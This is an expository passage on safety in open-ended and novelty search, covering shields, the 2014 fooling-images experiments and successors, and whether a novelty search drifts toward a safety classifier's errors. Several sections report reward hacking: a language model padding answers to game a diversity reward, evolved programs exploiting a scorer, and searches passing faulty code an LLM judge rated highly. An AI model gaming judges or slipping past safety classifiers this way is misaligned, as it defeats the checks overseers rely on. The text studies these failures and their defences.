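While a candidate runs, a shield checks each action before the candidate takes it and substitutes a safe one if necessary, so the search can evaluate a dangerous controller without letting it do damage. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of a robot helicopter with a fixed routine that takes over and makes the helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. The paper also warns that an agent in charge of a power grid could fail in many more ways than a designer can list. Sheth and colleagues name shielding as one technique that could constrain open-ended exploration.

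A shield needs a model of what will happen next. A robot moving at 1 metre per second that can brake at 0.5 metres per second squared needs 1 metre to stop, so the shield must start braking at least that far from a wall. If the floor is slippery and braking is half as strong, the robot needs 2 metres and hits the wall. A designer can allow for this by assuming the most slippery floor the robot might encounter, but then the robot cannot explore close to walls.

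Shielding also changes what the archive records. Controllers that would have crashed in different ways may all stop a metre from the same wall, so their descriptors are similar and the search treats them as one behaviour. Others may enter the archive as safe only because the shield stopped them. A designer should therefore record the shield's interventions with each controller and keep the shield in place when someone uses the controller outside the search.

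## Images that fooled the classifiers judging them

An experiment on images shows what can happen when a learned model, instead of an exact test, directs a search. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used MAP-Elites to evolve pictures that an image classifier would label with high confidence. They hoped people would recognise the pictures too, but many looked like static or abstract patterns, even though the classifier's confidence was as high as for photographs.

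### One niche for every class

An image classifier assigns a picture a confidence for each class, and these confidences add up to 100 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues gave each class its own niche and used the classifier's confidence in that class as the measure of performance. In ordinary MAP-Elites a candidate belongs in one cell, but here every new picture competed in all the niches and replaced the stored picture in any class where its confidence was higher.

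The table shows one such step for three classes, with invented figures.

| Class | Confidence for the stored picture | Confidence for the new picture | Picture kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starfish | 40% | 30% | Stored |
| Baseball | 55% | 20% | Stored |
| Remote control | 10% | 25% | New |

The new picture takes over the remote-control niche, although its confidence for starfish is higher. The search can then alter copies of it and keep any that raise the remote-control confidence further. No one checks whether a person would see a remote control in the picture.

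Nguyen and colleagues used two main classifiers, both now of historical interest. LeNet learned to recognise handwritten digits from the 60,000 training images in the MNIST collection, and it misclassified fewer than 1 per cent of new digits. AlexNet learned to sort photographs into 1,000 classes from 1.3 million ImageNet examples. Its top prediction was wrong for 42.6 per cent of new photographs.

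They also tried two encodings, which are ways of describing a picture so that evolution can alter it. The direct encoding stores every pixel separately. A picture for AlexNet had 256 by 256 pixels with three numbers each, or 196,608 numbers. The numbers started as random noise, and the search changed each one independently.

The indirect encoding uses a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small neural network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. Because the same network colours every pixel, its pictures tend to contain symmetry and repetition. If the horizontal coordinate passes through a bell-shaped function, for example, the left and right halves mirror each other. Users of the website Picbreeder had already bred CPPN pictures by selecting the ones they liked, and AlexNet's top label for these often fitted the name the breeder had chosen. So the encoding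 could produce pictures that both people and the classifier recognised.

### The confidence reached and what the pictures looked like

| Classifier | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Direct | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet | CPPN | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet | Direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet | CPPN | 5,000 | 88.11% |

The typical CPPN picture scored as well as a photograph that AlexNet classified correctly. AlexNet's median confidence was 86.7 per cent for those photographs and 60.3 per cent for all real photographs. The direct encoding did much worse on AlexNet, but it still produced static that scored at least 99 per cent confidence in 45 classes.

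Nguyen and colleagues decided themselves which pictures were unrecognisable and report no survey of viewers. They do not claim that the pictures were unrelated to their classes. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, the "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Someone who knew the label could often see why the classifier had assigned it. A few pictures, such as the "chain-link fence" and the "strawberry", did resemble their class.

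Nguyen and colleagues argue that the search only had to produce features that distinguish a class from other classes, and could leave out the rest of the object. Many pictures repeated one feature many times. When they removed some of the copies, the network's confidence often fell slightly, which suggests that it was responding to the parts more than to their arrangement.

The way a classifier calculates confidence makes this kind of error possible. AlexNet computes a raw score z for each class and converts the scores into confidences by the formula

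confidence in class i = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)]

The classifier's confidence depends only on the differences between its raw scores. With two classes and raw scores of 12 and 2, the confidence in the first class is 99.995 per cent. Raw scores of −5 and −15 give the same confidence, even though the picture has little in common with either class, and the network has no output for "none of these". Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the range of possible pictures a classifier assigns to a class may be far larger than the part its training examples occupy, and that a picture can lie deep inside that range and still be unlike any example. A model that also estimated how probable a picture is could discount such cases, but in 2014 models of that kind could not handle ImageNet, so Nguyen and colleagues did not test the idea.

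A second classifier gives only limited protection against pictures that fool the first. Nguyen and colleagues trained two networks that differed only in their random starting values, and evolved pictures against each. On ImageNet, the two networks gave the same first label to 64.4 per cent of the pictures, compared with about 0.1 per cent expected by chance. Both were at least 99 per cent confident in only 6.1 per cent of cases, so the second network would have lowered the scores of most pictures. That protection would not have lasted long if the search had also used the second network's output. When Nguyen and colleagues rewarded the average confidence of three different networks, the search reached at least 90 per cent in 231 of the 1,000 classes after 4,000 generations. An average of 90 per cent requires at least 70 per cent from each network.

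### Retraining on the fooling images

An obvious fix is to train the classifier on the images that fooled it. Nguyen and colleagues added CPPN pictures from the search to the training data as a new class of "fooling images" and trained a new network on the enlarged set. They then ran the search again against the new network.

For the digits, they repeated the retraining until they had 14 successors to the original network. They added 6,000 fooling images in the first round and 1,000 in each later one, and the new class eventually made up about a quarter of the training set. The successors classified ordinary digits about as well as the original, but the search still fooled them. The median confidence in its images was above 97 per cent for 12 of the 14 successors, and 72.5 and 76.1 per cent for the other two. In both cases, the median rose again for the next network in the series, even though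 it had been trained on more fooling images.

Nguyen and colleagues retrained the ImageNet classifier once, and its median confidence in fooling images fell from 88.1 per cent to 11.7 per cent. They had added 9,000 fooling images to the training set, about seven times as many images as an ordinary class contains, and report that retraining without this imbalance did not prevent fooling. They suspect that retraining worked better on ImageNet than on handwritten digits because CPPN pictures are easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits.

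A further test supports this explanation but also shows a drawback. Nguyen and colleagues gave the retrained network 70 recognisable pictures from Picbreeder, of a kind it had not seen in training, and it put 45 of them in the fooling class. The network had learned to identify the style of CPPN pictures in general, which helps to stop this particular search but makes the network bad at separating the search's failures from its successes. A designer who used it to screen candidates would have thrown out nearly two thirds of these pictures, which people had bred because they liked them. Nguyen and colleagues did not run a second round on ImageNet, so it is unknown whether the search would have found a way round the new class, as it did with the digits.

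### The same search as automated creativity

Nguyen and colleagues also presented much the same set-up as a success. In a companion paper, they introduced the innovation engine, the image search on which Ecoffet and colleagues later based their benchmark for selective discovery. An evolutionary algorithm produces variations, and a neural network judges which results are interesting. In Vice's *How Automating Evolution Could Give Machines Imaginations*, Clune described the engine as an attempt to recreate the process that produced jaguars, hawks and humans.

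The motive for using a classifier was a weakness of novelty search. If the behaviour descriptor of a picture is its pixels, two frames of random static are very different from each other, and the search can collect static for ever. A classifier should provide a better descriptor, because it should treat two frames of static as alike and a church and a mosque as different. But the fooling experiment showed that the classifier labels some static as a lion.

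According to *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces* (2025), the first innovation engines used a classifier's labels as niches and its confidence as the score, as the fooling experiment did. A fixed list of labels also limits how long such a search can keep producing new kinds of picture. The longer-term plan was to use a network that would form its own categories from unlabelled data.

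Lehman et al. report that the innovation engine produced many different interesting images, many of which both people and networks could recognise. Some resembled abstract "concept art", including two quite different pictures of prison cells. The engine's creators entered a selection in a juried student exhibition at the University of Wyoming. The museum hung the work beside art made by people, and visitors did not know it had evolved.

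The fooling paper also describes the exhibition, but identifies the entry as a selection of fooling images. The jury accepted 35.5 per cent of submissions and gave awards to 21.3 per cent, and the evolved work was accepted and won an award. *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (2018) lists both fooling images and innovation engines as successful uses of MAP-Elites. A picture counted as an error or an innovation depending on what someone wanted from it. A jury can admire a pattern of buttons without seeing a remote control in it, so the award is not evidence that the classifier was right.

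For anyone who wanted a picture of a remote control, the search returned both good and bad pictures. The classifier's confidence was high for both, so a person had to sort them by eye. This is easy with 1,000 pictures but much harder with 1,000 programs, whose faults may not be visible at all.

### A judge that scores and a judge that filters

The search in this experiment was rewarded for the classifier's confidence. A picture that scored 20 per cent replaced one that scored 10 in the same niche, and its offspring could then reach 30. The classifier's scores therefore guided the search towards the classifier's own errors, so the experiment does not prove that a search for novelty alone will get past a safety filter.

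A pass-or-fail filter gives a search no graded score to follow. The search might still find the filter's errors, but the experiment did not measure how often this would happen. The direct encoding result suggests that some errors are hard to find even with a graded score, since the median confidence on AlexNet reached only about 22 per cent after 20,000 generations.

The demand for variety was not the cause either. Nguyen and colleagues report, without giving the data, that evolving pictures for one class at a time gave the same result. They also produced mostly unrecognisable pictures at 99.99 per cent confidence by gradient ascent, which calculates how to change each pixel to raise the confidence and involves no evolution or archive. The niches added breadth by letting one run search for errors in all 1,000 classes.

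The experiment is therefore good evidence about optimising against a learned judge. It bears directly on novelty scores that include a model's estimate of safety, as some of Sheth and colleagues' proposals would. For a judge that only controls entry to the archive, the experiment shows only that errors exist, that they are varied, and that a second judge may share them.

### Newer image models

The weakness persists in classifiers much better than AlexNet. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated the evolutionary experiments on AlexNet and two later networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, the second of which is a transformer, the type of network that also underlies language models. They also tried a simpler attack of their own, which uses no population or archive. It starts from a black picture, changes one randomly chosen colour value at a time and keeps the change if the classifier's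 confidence rises. The final pictures were still almost entirely black, with less than 4 per cent of their pixels altered.

Gupta and colleagues then retrained each network with an added class of fooling images and attacked it again. The table gives the median confidence, in per cent, before and after retraining.

| Network | CPPN, before | CPPN, after | Direct, before | Direct, after | Single changes, before | Single changes, after |
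|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.81 | 83.97 | 99.91 | 99.72 | 96.85 | 97.24 |
| ResNet-50 | 51.62 | 60.05 | 79.51 | 2.60 | 98.02 | 99.72 |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.48 | 75.42 | 99.49 | 99.95 | 99.61 | 99.99 |

The columns are not directly comparable because the attacks used different numbers of evaluations per class: about 2,000 for the CPPN attack, 50,000 for the direct attack, and, for the attack by single changes, 50,000 before retraining and 150,000 after. Even so, ViT-B/16 was clearly easier to fool with noise than the older ResNet-50. With only 8,000 evaluations per class, the direct encoding reached 95 per cent on ViT-B/16 and less than 30 per cent on the other two classifiers.

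Retraining worked in only one of the nine cases, ResNet-50 against the direct encoding. This looks much worse than Nguyen and colleagues' result on ImageNet, possibly because Gupta and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each network. The last layer can reweigh the features that earlier layers detect, but it cannot change which features they detect. The repair may require changing the earlier layers too.

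Today's multimodal models, which take in both pictures and text, have related faults. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) misled commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, by subtly altering images. These were deliberate attacks, not by-products of an open-ended search.

*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment closer to the original. It rebuilt Picbreeder with multimodal models, mostly Gemini 2.5 Pro, in place of human users. In each session, a model started from random pictures or one from a shared archive, chose parents over 20 generations and published one result. The model was told to look for pictures that resemble familiar objects, and it chose the ones it preferred rather than trying to raise a confidence score.

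In one version, Earle and colleagues drew a personality for each session from a list of 1,000. Between 10 and 20 per cent of the resulting archive was dense, mostly grey patterns that they could not interpret. These patterns hardly appeared in their other experiments with the same model. Their project page, *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, compares them to the fooling images of 2014. The smaller models they tried had the same problem even without personalities, and two open models from the Qwen family produced little except noise.

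The patterns also did well on a measure of variety. Earle and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro caption every picture, then measured how much the captions varied in meaning. The archive with 1,000 personalities scored 0.734, about the same as the human-made archive's 0.730. The same model chose the pictures and captioned them, so a pattern it misidentified could affect both which pictures were published and how they were described.

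Earle and colleagues regard the patterns as something like adversarial images, but they have not tested this on people. Another possible explanation is that the models were following instructions, since some of the personalities called for noise. One preferred images that look like tracking errors on magnetic tape, and another liked bad television reception. Static suited these characters, even if the general instructions asked for familiar objects. Earle and colleagues suggest captioning each pattern several times to see whether the descriptions agree. If they vary widely, one pattern may be satisfying many different personalities.

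## Whether a search for novelty seeks out the errors of a safety classifier

The fooling images came from a search that rewarded high confidence. In a search for novelty, a classifier might only decide which candidates enter the archive. A safety classifier is a learned model that does this by labeling candidates as safe or unsafe. Its miss rate is the share of unsafe candidates that it labels safe. Sheth and colleagues warn that a search for diversity can inadvertently move into unsafe regions. A stronger claim is that a novelty reward turns the search into an adversary of any safety classifier inside it, even though nothing in the algorithm refers to the classifier's mistakes. The reasoning behind this claim holds under certain conditions, but most of the evidence comes from searches that had a goal.

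### How novelty can favour the candidates a classifier misses

A safety classifier learns from examples labelled before the search began, and it usually makes more mistakes on inputs unlike those examples. Novelty search rewards candidates for being unlike earlier candidates, but these may still resemble the training examples, which may include things the search has not yet produced. However, a search that starts near the training examples and keeps moving away from what it has already found will probably eventually produce candidates unlike the training examples, and the classifier will then tend to miss a larger share of unsafe candidates.

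The gate makes the unsafe candidates it misses look more novel. Those it catches never enter the archive, so a missed one has few close neighbours there and receives a high novelty score. The search is then likely to pick it as a parent, and many of its offspring may inherit the features that misled the classifier.

In a hypothetical example, a classifier misses 1 per cent of the unsafe candidates that resemble its training examples and 50 per cent of the others. The search generates 10,000 candidates near its starting point and another 10,000 after it has moved away.

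| | Early batch | Later batch |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe candidates | 100 (1%) | 500 (5%) |
| Share of these unlike the training examples | 2% | 59% |
| Miss rate | 2% | 30% |
| Unsafe candidates that enter the archive | 2 | 150 |

The classifier is the same in both columns. The number of unsafe candidates that get past it rises 75-fold, because they are 5 times as common and the classifier misses 15 times as large a share of them. Someone who tested the classifier only on the early batch would measure a miss rate of 2 per cent and have no sign that the rate would rise.

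If the classifier accepts every safe candidate, the 150 unsafe ones make up only 1.6 per cent of the candidates it admits from the later batch. But if their novelty makes each ten times as likely as a safe candidate to become a parent, they produce about 14 per cent of the next offspring.

### What strengthens or weakens the pressure

The pressure toward the classifier's errors grows as the safe region fills up. Suppose a classifier replaces the fixed penalty in the earlier example of robots on a line, where stopping beyond 10 was unsafe, and it rejects every unsafe robot except those that stop between 13 and 14. As the safe region fills up, the best score a safe robot can get falls from 2.5 to 0.63. A robot that stops at 14 would score 4 throughout, which is 1.6 times the best safe score at first and 6.4 times by the end.

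Once that robot is in the archive, other robots that exploit the same error score lower. A second robot at 14 scores 0, and one at 13 scores 1. The search adds robots to this stretch until it is about as crowded as the safe region, then moves elsewhere. If it eventually fills all the accepted positions evenly, about 9 per cent of the archive will be unsafe, because 1 of the 11 accepted units is unsafe. A search with a fixed objective has no such limit and can fill its population with variants of whichever error scores highest, but it lacks novelty search's incentive to find every error.

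The pressure is weaker when the search can't run out of safe novelty. If the line had no end on the left and a mutation could move a robot 5 units, the search could always find a safe robot with a score of 5, which is higher than 4. A missed robot might still become a parent if the search picks several parents, but it would no longer have an advantage over the best safe robots.

The search must also be able to reach the error. The classifier rejects every robot between 10 and 13, so if a mutation moves a robot by at most 2 units, no lineage can cross that gap. Larger mutations remove this protection. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), which covers language models that evolve code for computer systems, reports that exploits were more frequent and subtler when the model could rewrite a whole file than when it could make only small edits. Limiting the size of mutations reduces novelty, because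 it also keeps the search from reaching any safe region beyond the gap.

Whether the search seeks out the classifier's errors also depends on the descriptor. If the descriptor does not distinguish an unsafe candidate from the safe ones, an unsafe candidate that the classifier misses falls in a crowded part of the archive and gets no extra novelty.

A graded safety score also rewards high confidence, as the search for fooling images did. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) uses the term novelty-augmented optimisation for a search that adds novelty to an objective. That objective could be a classifier's confidence that a candidate is safe. Suppose two unsafe candidates, each with a novelty of 4, are labelled safe with confidences of 55 and 99 per cent. A gate set at 50 per cent passes both and leaves their scores equal. If the search instead adds 5 times the confidence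 to the novelty, they score 6.75 and 8.95, so the search favours unsafe candidates that the classifier is more confident are safe.

A gate has a different weakness if it checks only part of a candidate. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) describes a language model trained on school mathematics problems with two rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for varied responses. The model learned to answer correctly and then add random or irrelevant text, which made its responses look diverse. When the researchers scaled the diversity reward by how similar the response was to the question, the model added superficially related text instead. The problem did not occur with a reward model, a learned model that gives responses graded scores, because it judged the whole response and not only the final answer. This was reinforcement learning without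 an archive, but it is fairly direct evidence that a model rewarded for variety can learn to get around a pass-or-fail test.

### Quality-diversity search against a learned judge

In *Deep Surrogate Assisted MAP-Elites for Automated Hearthstone Deckbuilding*, Zhang, Fontaine and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment that comes close to testing the claim. Hearthstone is a card game in which each player brings a deck of 30 cards. Evaluating one deck took 200 simulated games, so they trained a neural network to predict how well a deck would do, how long its games would last and how many cards its player would hold. MAP-Elites searched for decks using these predictions, and the simulator then measured how the resulting decks performed.

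They expected that if the network was trained only once, on random decks, the search would find decks that the network wrongly rated highly, and these errors would never be corrected. They compared this version with one that retrained the network on the decks the search found. The table gives averages over five runs, all based on simulated games.

| Method | Share of cells filled | Sum of performance over all filled cells |
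|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites without a network | 14.4% | 137 |
| Network trained once on 10,000 random decks | 21.6% | 195 |
| Network retrained during the search | 31.9% | 339 |

The results fit Zhang and colleagues' expectation, although even the fixed network was better than none. The retrained network's predictions of a deck's performance were still typically off by about 4 points on a scale from −30 to 30. When they ran a new search against this network and then played out the decks, 44 per cent kept a place in an archive rebuilt from the real results, and only 3 per cent belonged in the predicted cell. The other 56 per cent were not all bad decks, since two decks that turn out to play alike compete for one cell.

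*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) reports on a MAP-Elites search that wrote opinion pieces and short stories, with a language model judging both quality and variety. Six people rated 140 of the texts, with two ratings per text. People generally preferred texts that the model scored higher, but this relationship disappeared among the highest-scoring texts. With the standard method of variation, texts from runs that began with hand-written examples averaged 3.9 out of 5 in the human ratings, compared with 2.2 for runs that began without them. The paper suggests that the runs without examples may have drifted towards unusual texts that the judge overrated, as one would expect if judges are least reliable on unfamiliar inputs.

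Both experiments, like the fooling experiment, rewarded candidates according to a learned model's estimate of their quality. The experiments show that a search for varied candidates encounters the model's errors, but they do not separate the effect of seeking variety from the effect of seeking a high score. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (Anne, Turati and colleagues, 2026) describes using quality-diversity search to test systems for safety failures, which does not separate the two effects either.

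### Evidence from searches with a goal

Research on over-optimising against a judge mostly concerns systems that maximise a single score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises a 2023 experiment in which a fixed "gold" reward model stood in for human raters. As training against an imperfect reward model moved the language model away from its starting point, the gold reward rose and then fell.

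An imperfect judge does not always lead to such a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a judge whose scores are all wrong by the same amount. It still ranks candidates correctly, so choosing the best-scoring ones does no harm. The harm arises when the judge's errors favour the kind of candidate the optimiser is looking for.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with three possible outputs, one of which has a probability of only 2 per cent but receives the highest reward because the reward model overrates it. Optimisation multiplies each output's probability by exp(r/λ), where r is the reward and a smaller λ means stronger optimisation, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the rare output's reward is 0.2 higher than that of the other two and λ is 0.05 (invented figures), its probability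 rises from 2 to about 53 per cent. Optimisation favours this output because the reward model overrates it, whereas a novelty search would favour it for being rare and would need the safety classifier only to accept it.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured a decline like the one from 2023. They trained a language model to answer medical questions, with a small commercial model as the judge, marking each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 training steps, this judge and a stronger one from another company also graded answers to separate test questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score climbed to 72 per cent. In a similar experiment with science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak. The model's answers also became more uniform and followed templates.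 A novelty reward would discourage that uniformity, but the more varied answers might exploit other errors in the judge.

When a search has a goal, one error can spread widely, as program evolution shows. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) examined searches in which a language model repeatedly edits programs. One task was to schedule 300 database transactions, but the scorer gave five times the baseline score to a program that scheduled only 3 of them. In the worst run, the 69 top-scoring programs all used this exploit. The scorer was ordinary code with a missing check, so the example illustrates selection rather than learned judges.

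A novelty search would reward those 69 programs differently depending on its descriptor. If the descriptor recorded how many transactions a program scheduled, the exploit would count as novel the first time, and later programs that used it would score close to 0. If the descriptor compared the programs' text, all 69 distinct programs could count as new.

A search can find a judge's errors without looking for them. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026), one language model wrote solutions to four short programming tasks and another, Claude Opus 4.8, judged them. Half of each solution's score came from the judge and half from tests. The search ran for 12 rounds, keeping the best two of every eight solutions as the basis for the next eight. In a task about merging ranges of numbers, 90 of 96 solutions in one run and 93 in another scored at least 0.8 but failed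 a hidden set of tests. The winning program merged 1–2 with 3–4, although these ranges do not touch, and the judge cited the faulty line as a reason for full marks.

The gap between the score and the hidden tests was present from the first round, so selection mostly preserved a mistake that the writing model already made and the judge failed to detect. Gozel also tried converting the judge's score to pass or fail, but this did not prevent the problem. A pass/fail gate can stop a search from pursuing ever higher scores, but it does not help against errors that occur without selection pressure. The study is small, and two of its four tasks showed no such gap.

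None of these experiments measured a safety classifier's miss rate inside a novelty search. A simple test would use a task such as the maze, where an exact rule can identify every unsafe candidate. The experimenter would train a classifier on a sample of candidates, use it as the gate, and run the search twice, choosing parents for novelty in one run and at random in the other. The experimenter would then count the misses in each run with the exact rule, which would play no part in selection. If choosing for novelty leads the search to the classifier's errors, the novelty run should have more misses than the random run, and the difference should grow as the safe region fills up.

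### Defences and their cost in novelty

One defence is to require each candidate to pass several classifiers. If three classifiers each missed 30 per cent of the unsafe candidates in the later batch, and their errors were independent, all three would miss only 2.7 per cent, and about 14 would enter instead of 150. However, classifiers trained on similar data tend to share errors, as the fooling images showed. If every classifier missed the same 75 candidates, those would enter no matter how many classifiers the designer added. Adding classifiers also means that more safe candidates are rejected by mistake. If each of the three independently rejects 10 per cent of safe candidates, together they reject 27 per cent. These losses probably fall most heavily on unfamiliar candidates, which are the ones a novelty search is meant to find.

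*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes groups of reward models as a practical way to reduce over-optimisation that also gives an estimate of uncertainty. Yang and colleagues got a similar effect from one judge by ignoring a random selection of its criteria at each training step, so that the model could not rely on any one of them. When they dropped about half the criteria, the stronger judge's score on the science questions fell 16.4 points from its peak instead of 21.5.

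A second classifier should make different mistakes from the first, but it need not be more capable. When the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 judged Gozel's range-merging task, only 4 of the 96 solutions in the run scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests. The smaller judge also solved the task itself in all three attempts, while the larger one solved it in one. Gozel also had judges write their own solution before comparing it with a candidate. With the larger judge, this stopped failing solutions from getting high scores on the range-merging task, but it made the problem worse on another task, where the judge's own solution was wrong.

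A held-out classifier, which plays no part in the search, can reveal how many errors the search is finding. It does not reduce novelty because it blocks nothing. The stronger judge in Yang and colleagues' experiment had this role, but it cost 20 times as much as the training judge, so they could afford it only for periodic checks. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes a strict separation between the final test data and the AI agents that search for ways to correct faults in language models. The data belong to a user account that the agents have no permission to read.

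Such a classifier can still share the gate's blind spots. It also loses some of its independence each time the designer acts on its results. If the designer runs ten searches and keeps the one with the fewest apparent misses, the choice favours searches whose unsafe products the held-out classifier happened not to detect. Using the classifier to filter the final products is safer than using it to choose parents, because a final filter gives the search no information.

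Rejecting inputs unlike the training data addresses the mechanism most directly but sacrifices the most novelty. In the later batch, it would exclude the 295 unsafe candidates that the classifier handles badly, and the classifier would miss about 2 of the remaining 205. But if 59 per cent of the safe candidates are also unfamiliar, the same proportion as among the unsafe ones, the search would lose more than 5,600 of its 9,500 safe candidates. It would be confined to a fixed neighbourhood of the training data, where it would eventually run out of new behaviour. The test for unfamiliarity is usually another learned model, which also makes errors.

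Periodic retraining lets the permitted region grow. *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (2024) describes a loop much like the one in the Hearthstone experiment. At first the archive fills with candidates that the network predicts badly. The experimenters then label a sample of them in a simulator and retrain the network, whose predictions gradually improve. Zhang and colleagues also found that restarting the inner search with an empty archive after each retraining worked better than continuing with the old one. They kept the decks that the simulator had already tested, so a restart did not lose their real discoveries.

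A card-game simulator can generate correct labels for as long as the experimenters can run it. But safety labels often require human judgement, and someone has to find the misses before a classifier can learn from them. In the later batch, a random sample of 200 accepted candidates would contain only about 3 of the 150 misses. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining reward models on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but that the gains shrink with each round. A retrained classifier may also reject too much, like the image classifier that learned to label a whole style of picture as fooling images.

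Human reviewers can find misses faster by checking the most novel candidates first, because the mechanism that makes missed candidates likely to be selected as parents also puts them near the top of the novelty ranking. If 100 of the 150 misses were among the 500 most novel candidates, reviewers would find one in every five checks instead of one in about 64. Sheth and colleagues suggest a tiered arrangement where lightweight monitors screen everything and pass doubtful cases to more capable supervisors. A monitor that misclassifies a case with high confidence would not pass it on, so the arrangement would work better if high novelty also triggered a review.

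Human review slows the search more than it reduces novelty, because the search has to wait for the reviewers. If the search continues without them, an unsafe candidate may have many descendants before anyone looks at it, and removing them all would also remove any that are safe. Human labels are also not always consistent. In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, two people read each text and assigned it to one of three categories, such as romance, horror or neither. They agreed 73 per cent of the time.

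## Language models as judges of what is interesting: OMNI

A novelty score measures how different two candidates are, but not whether the difference matters. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that could spend forever rearranging silverware because every arrangement is slightly new. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of kicking a ball into a goal at slightly different positions. An agent can learn all these tasks, and a distance measure may count each as new, but few people would want the agent to spend its training on them.

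Researchers have proposed many formulas for what makes a task worth exploring. Zhang and colleagues argue that these keep failing because a search that optimises the formula finds trivial candidates that score well. Their system, OMNI ("Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness"), replaces the formula with an interestingness judge, a language model that decides whether a candidate is worth keeping or pursuing. In earlier systems, people made these decisions.

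### People choosing pictures and robots

The best-known of these systems is Picbreeder, a website that ran from 2008 to about 2016. A visitor saw 15 pictures, chose one or more as parents for the next 15, and continued until one was worth publishing. Other visitors could then start from the published picture, which mattered because one person usually tires after 10 to 20 generations. Earle and colleagues used a record of 9,758 published pictures and their ancestry when they rebuilt the site with multimodal models as the users. In one human line of descent, a face became an eye, then a frog, then a car. The models reached a similar car through a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament. They think that people generally took bigger steps than the models and produced a more varied archive.

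The visitors, who had no common goal, bred a picture of a skull in 74 generations. Woolley and Stanley then used the same evolutionary algorithm but rewarded pictures for resembling the skull. According to *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, all 20 attempts failed to reproduce it, although each ran for 30,000 generations. The skull's ancestors presumably did not look much like skulls, so people kept them for other reasons.

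In that paper, Woolley and Stanley combined human choice with novelty search, using the robot mazes from Lehman and Stanley's experiments. The user sees 12 robots, each with the path it took through the maze, selects the promising ones and chooses one of three operations. "Step" breeds one new generation from the selected robots. "Novelty" creates 250 variants and runs a novelty search in the background until it has at least 12 robots that are new enough for the archive, then shows them to the user. "Optimize" runs an ordinary search for the goal, which is useful once a robot is close.

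Six users familiar with evolutionary algorithms each solved both mazes five times. The table gives the average number of robots each method evaluated before it found a solution, over 30 runs.

| Method | Medium maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| User with novelty search | 6,729 | 7,481 |
| Novelty search alone | 22,116 | 33,320 |
| Search for the goal | 55,066 | Only 4 of 30 runs succeeded |
| Search rewarded for progress along the correct route | 22,594 | 26,954 |

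A run took about 30 human choices and, on average, less than seven minutes. Users could see the way through the maze, so the last row shows the results when the algorithm was given the same route. It still did worse than the runs with human choices. Woolley and Stanley suggest that users also noticed subtler signs that are hard to write into a formula, such as needless loops in a robot's path. But mazes may suit human intuition unusually well, and the paper leaves other tasks to future experiments.

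The users kept the search out of dead ends, and someone could use the same controls to keep it away from danger. But a user working on the hard maze, who made 32 choices from screens of 12, would have seen fewer than 400 of the 7,481 robots, or about 5 per cent. The program had also run those robots before it displayed them.

### What OMNI asks the language model

OMNI trains an agent by reinforcement learning on tasks from a pool. It combines two signals to set how often the agent practises each task.

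One signal is learning progress, which measures how quickly the agent's success rate on a task is changing. The algorithm tests the agent on every task at regular intervals and corrects the success rate for luck:

corrected rate = (agent's rate − random player's rate) / (1 − random player's rate)

If random actions succeed 20 per cent of the time and the agent succeeds 60 per cent of the time, the corrected rate is 0.5. The algorithm keeps two running averages of this rate, p_recent, which reacts quickly, and p_gradual, which reacts slowly. It then calculates

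learning progress = |f(p_recent) − f(p_gradual)|

where f(p) = 0.9p / (p + 0.1(1 − 2p)). The function f magnifies changes at low success rates, because tasks at which the agent rarely succeeds are more likely to be new to it. If p_gradual is 0.1 and p_recent is 0.2, learning progress is 0.19. If they are 0.8 and 0.9, it is only 0.015. Because the formula ignores the sign of the change, the agent also returns to tasks that it is forgetting.

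Learning progress screens out tasks that are too hard or already familiar, but not trivial ones. An agent that can collect one piece of wood will make rapid progress at collecting two, then three. The other signal, the language model's judgement, is meant to screen out these trivial tasks. The prompt contains a description of the environment, the goal of learning as many different skills as possible, the tasks that the agent already does well, and the tasks to judge, which the model labels as interesting or not.

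The algorithm first labels the agent's most successful task, such as collecting wood, as interesting and prompts the model to identify which of the others are boring in comparison. The model might label collecting 2 to 10 pieces of wood as boring. The algorithm then adds the most successful unlabelled task, such as placing a table, to the interesting set and prompts the model again, repeating this until every task has a label.

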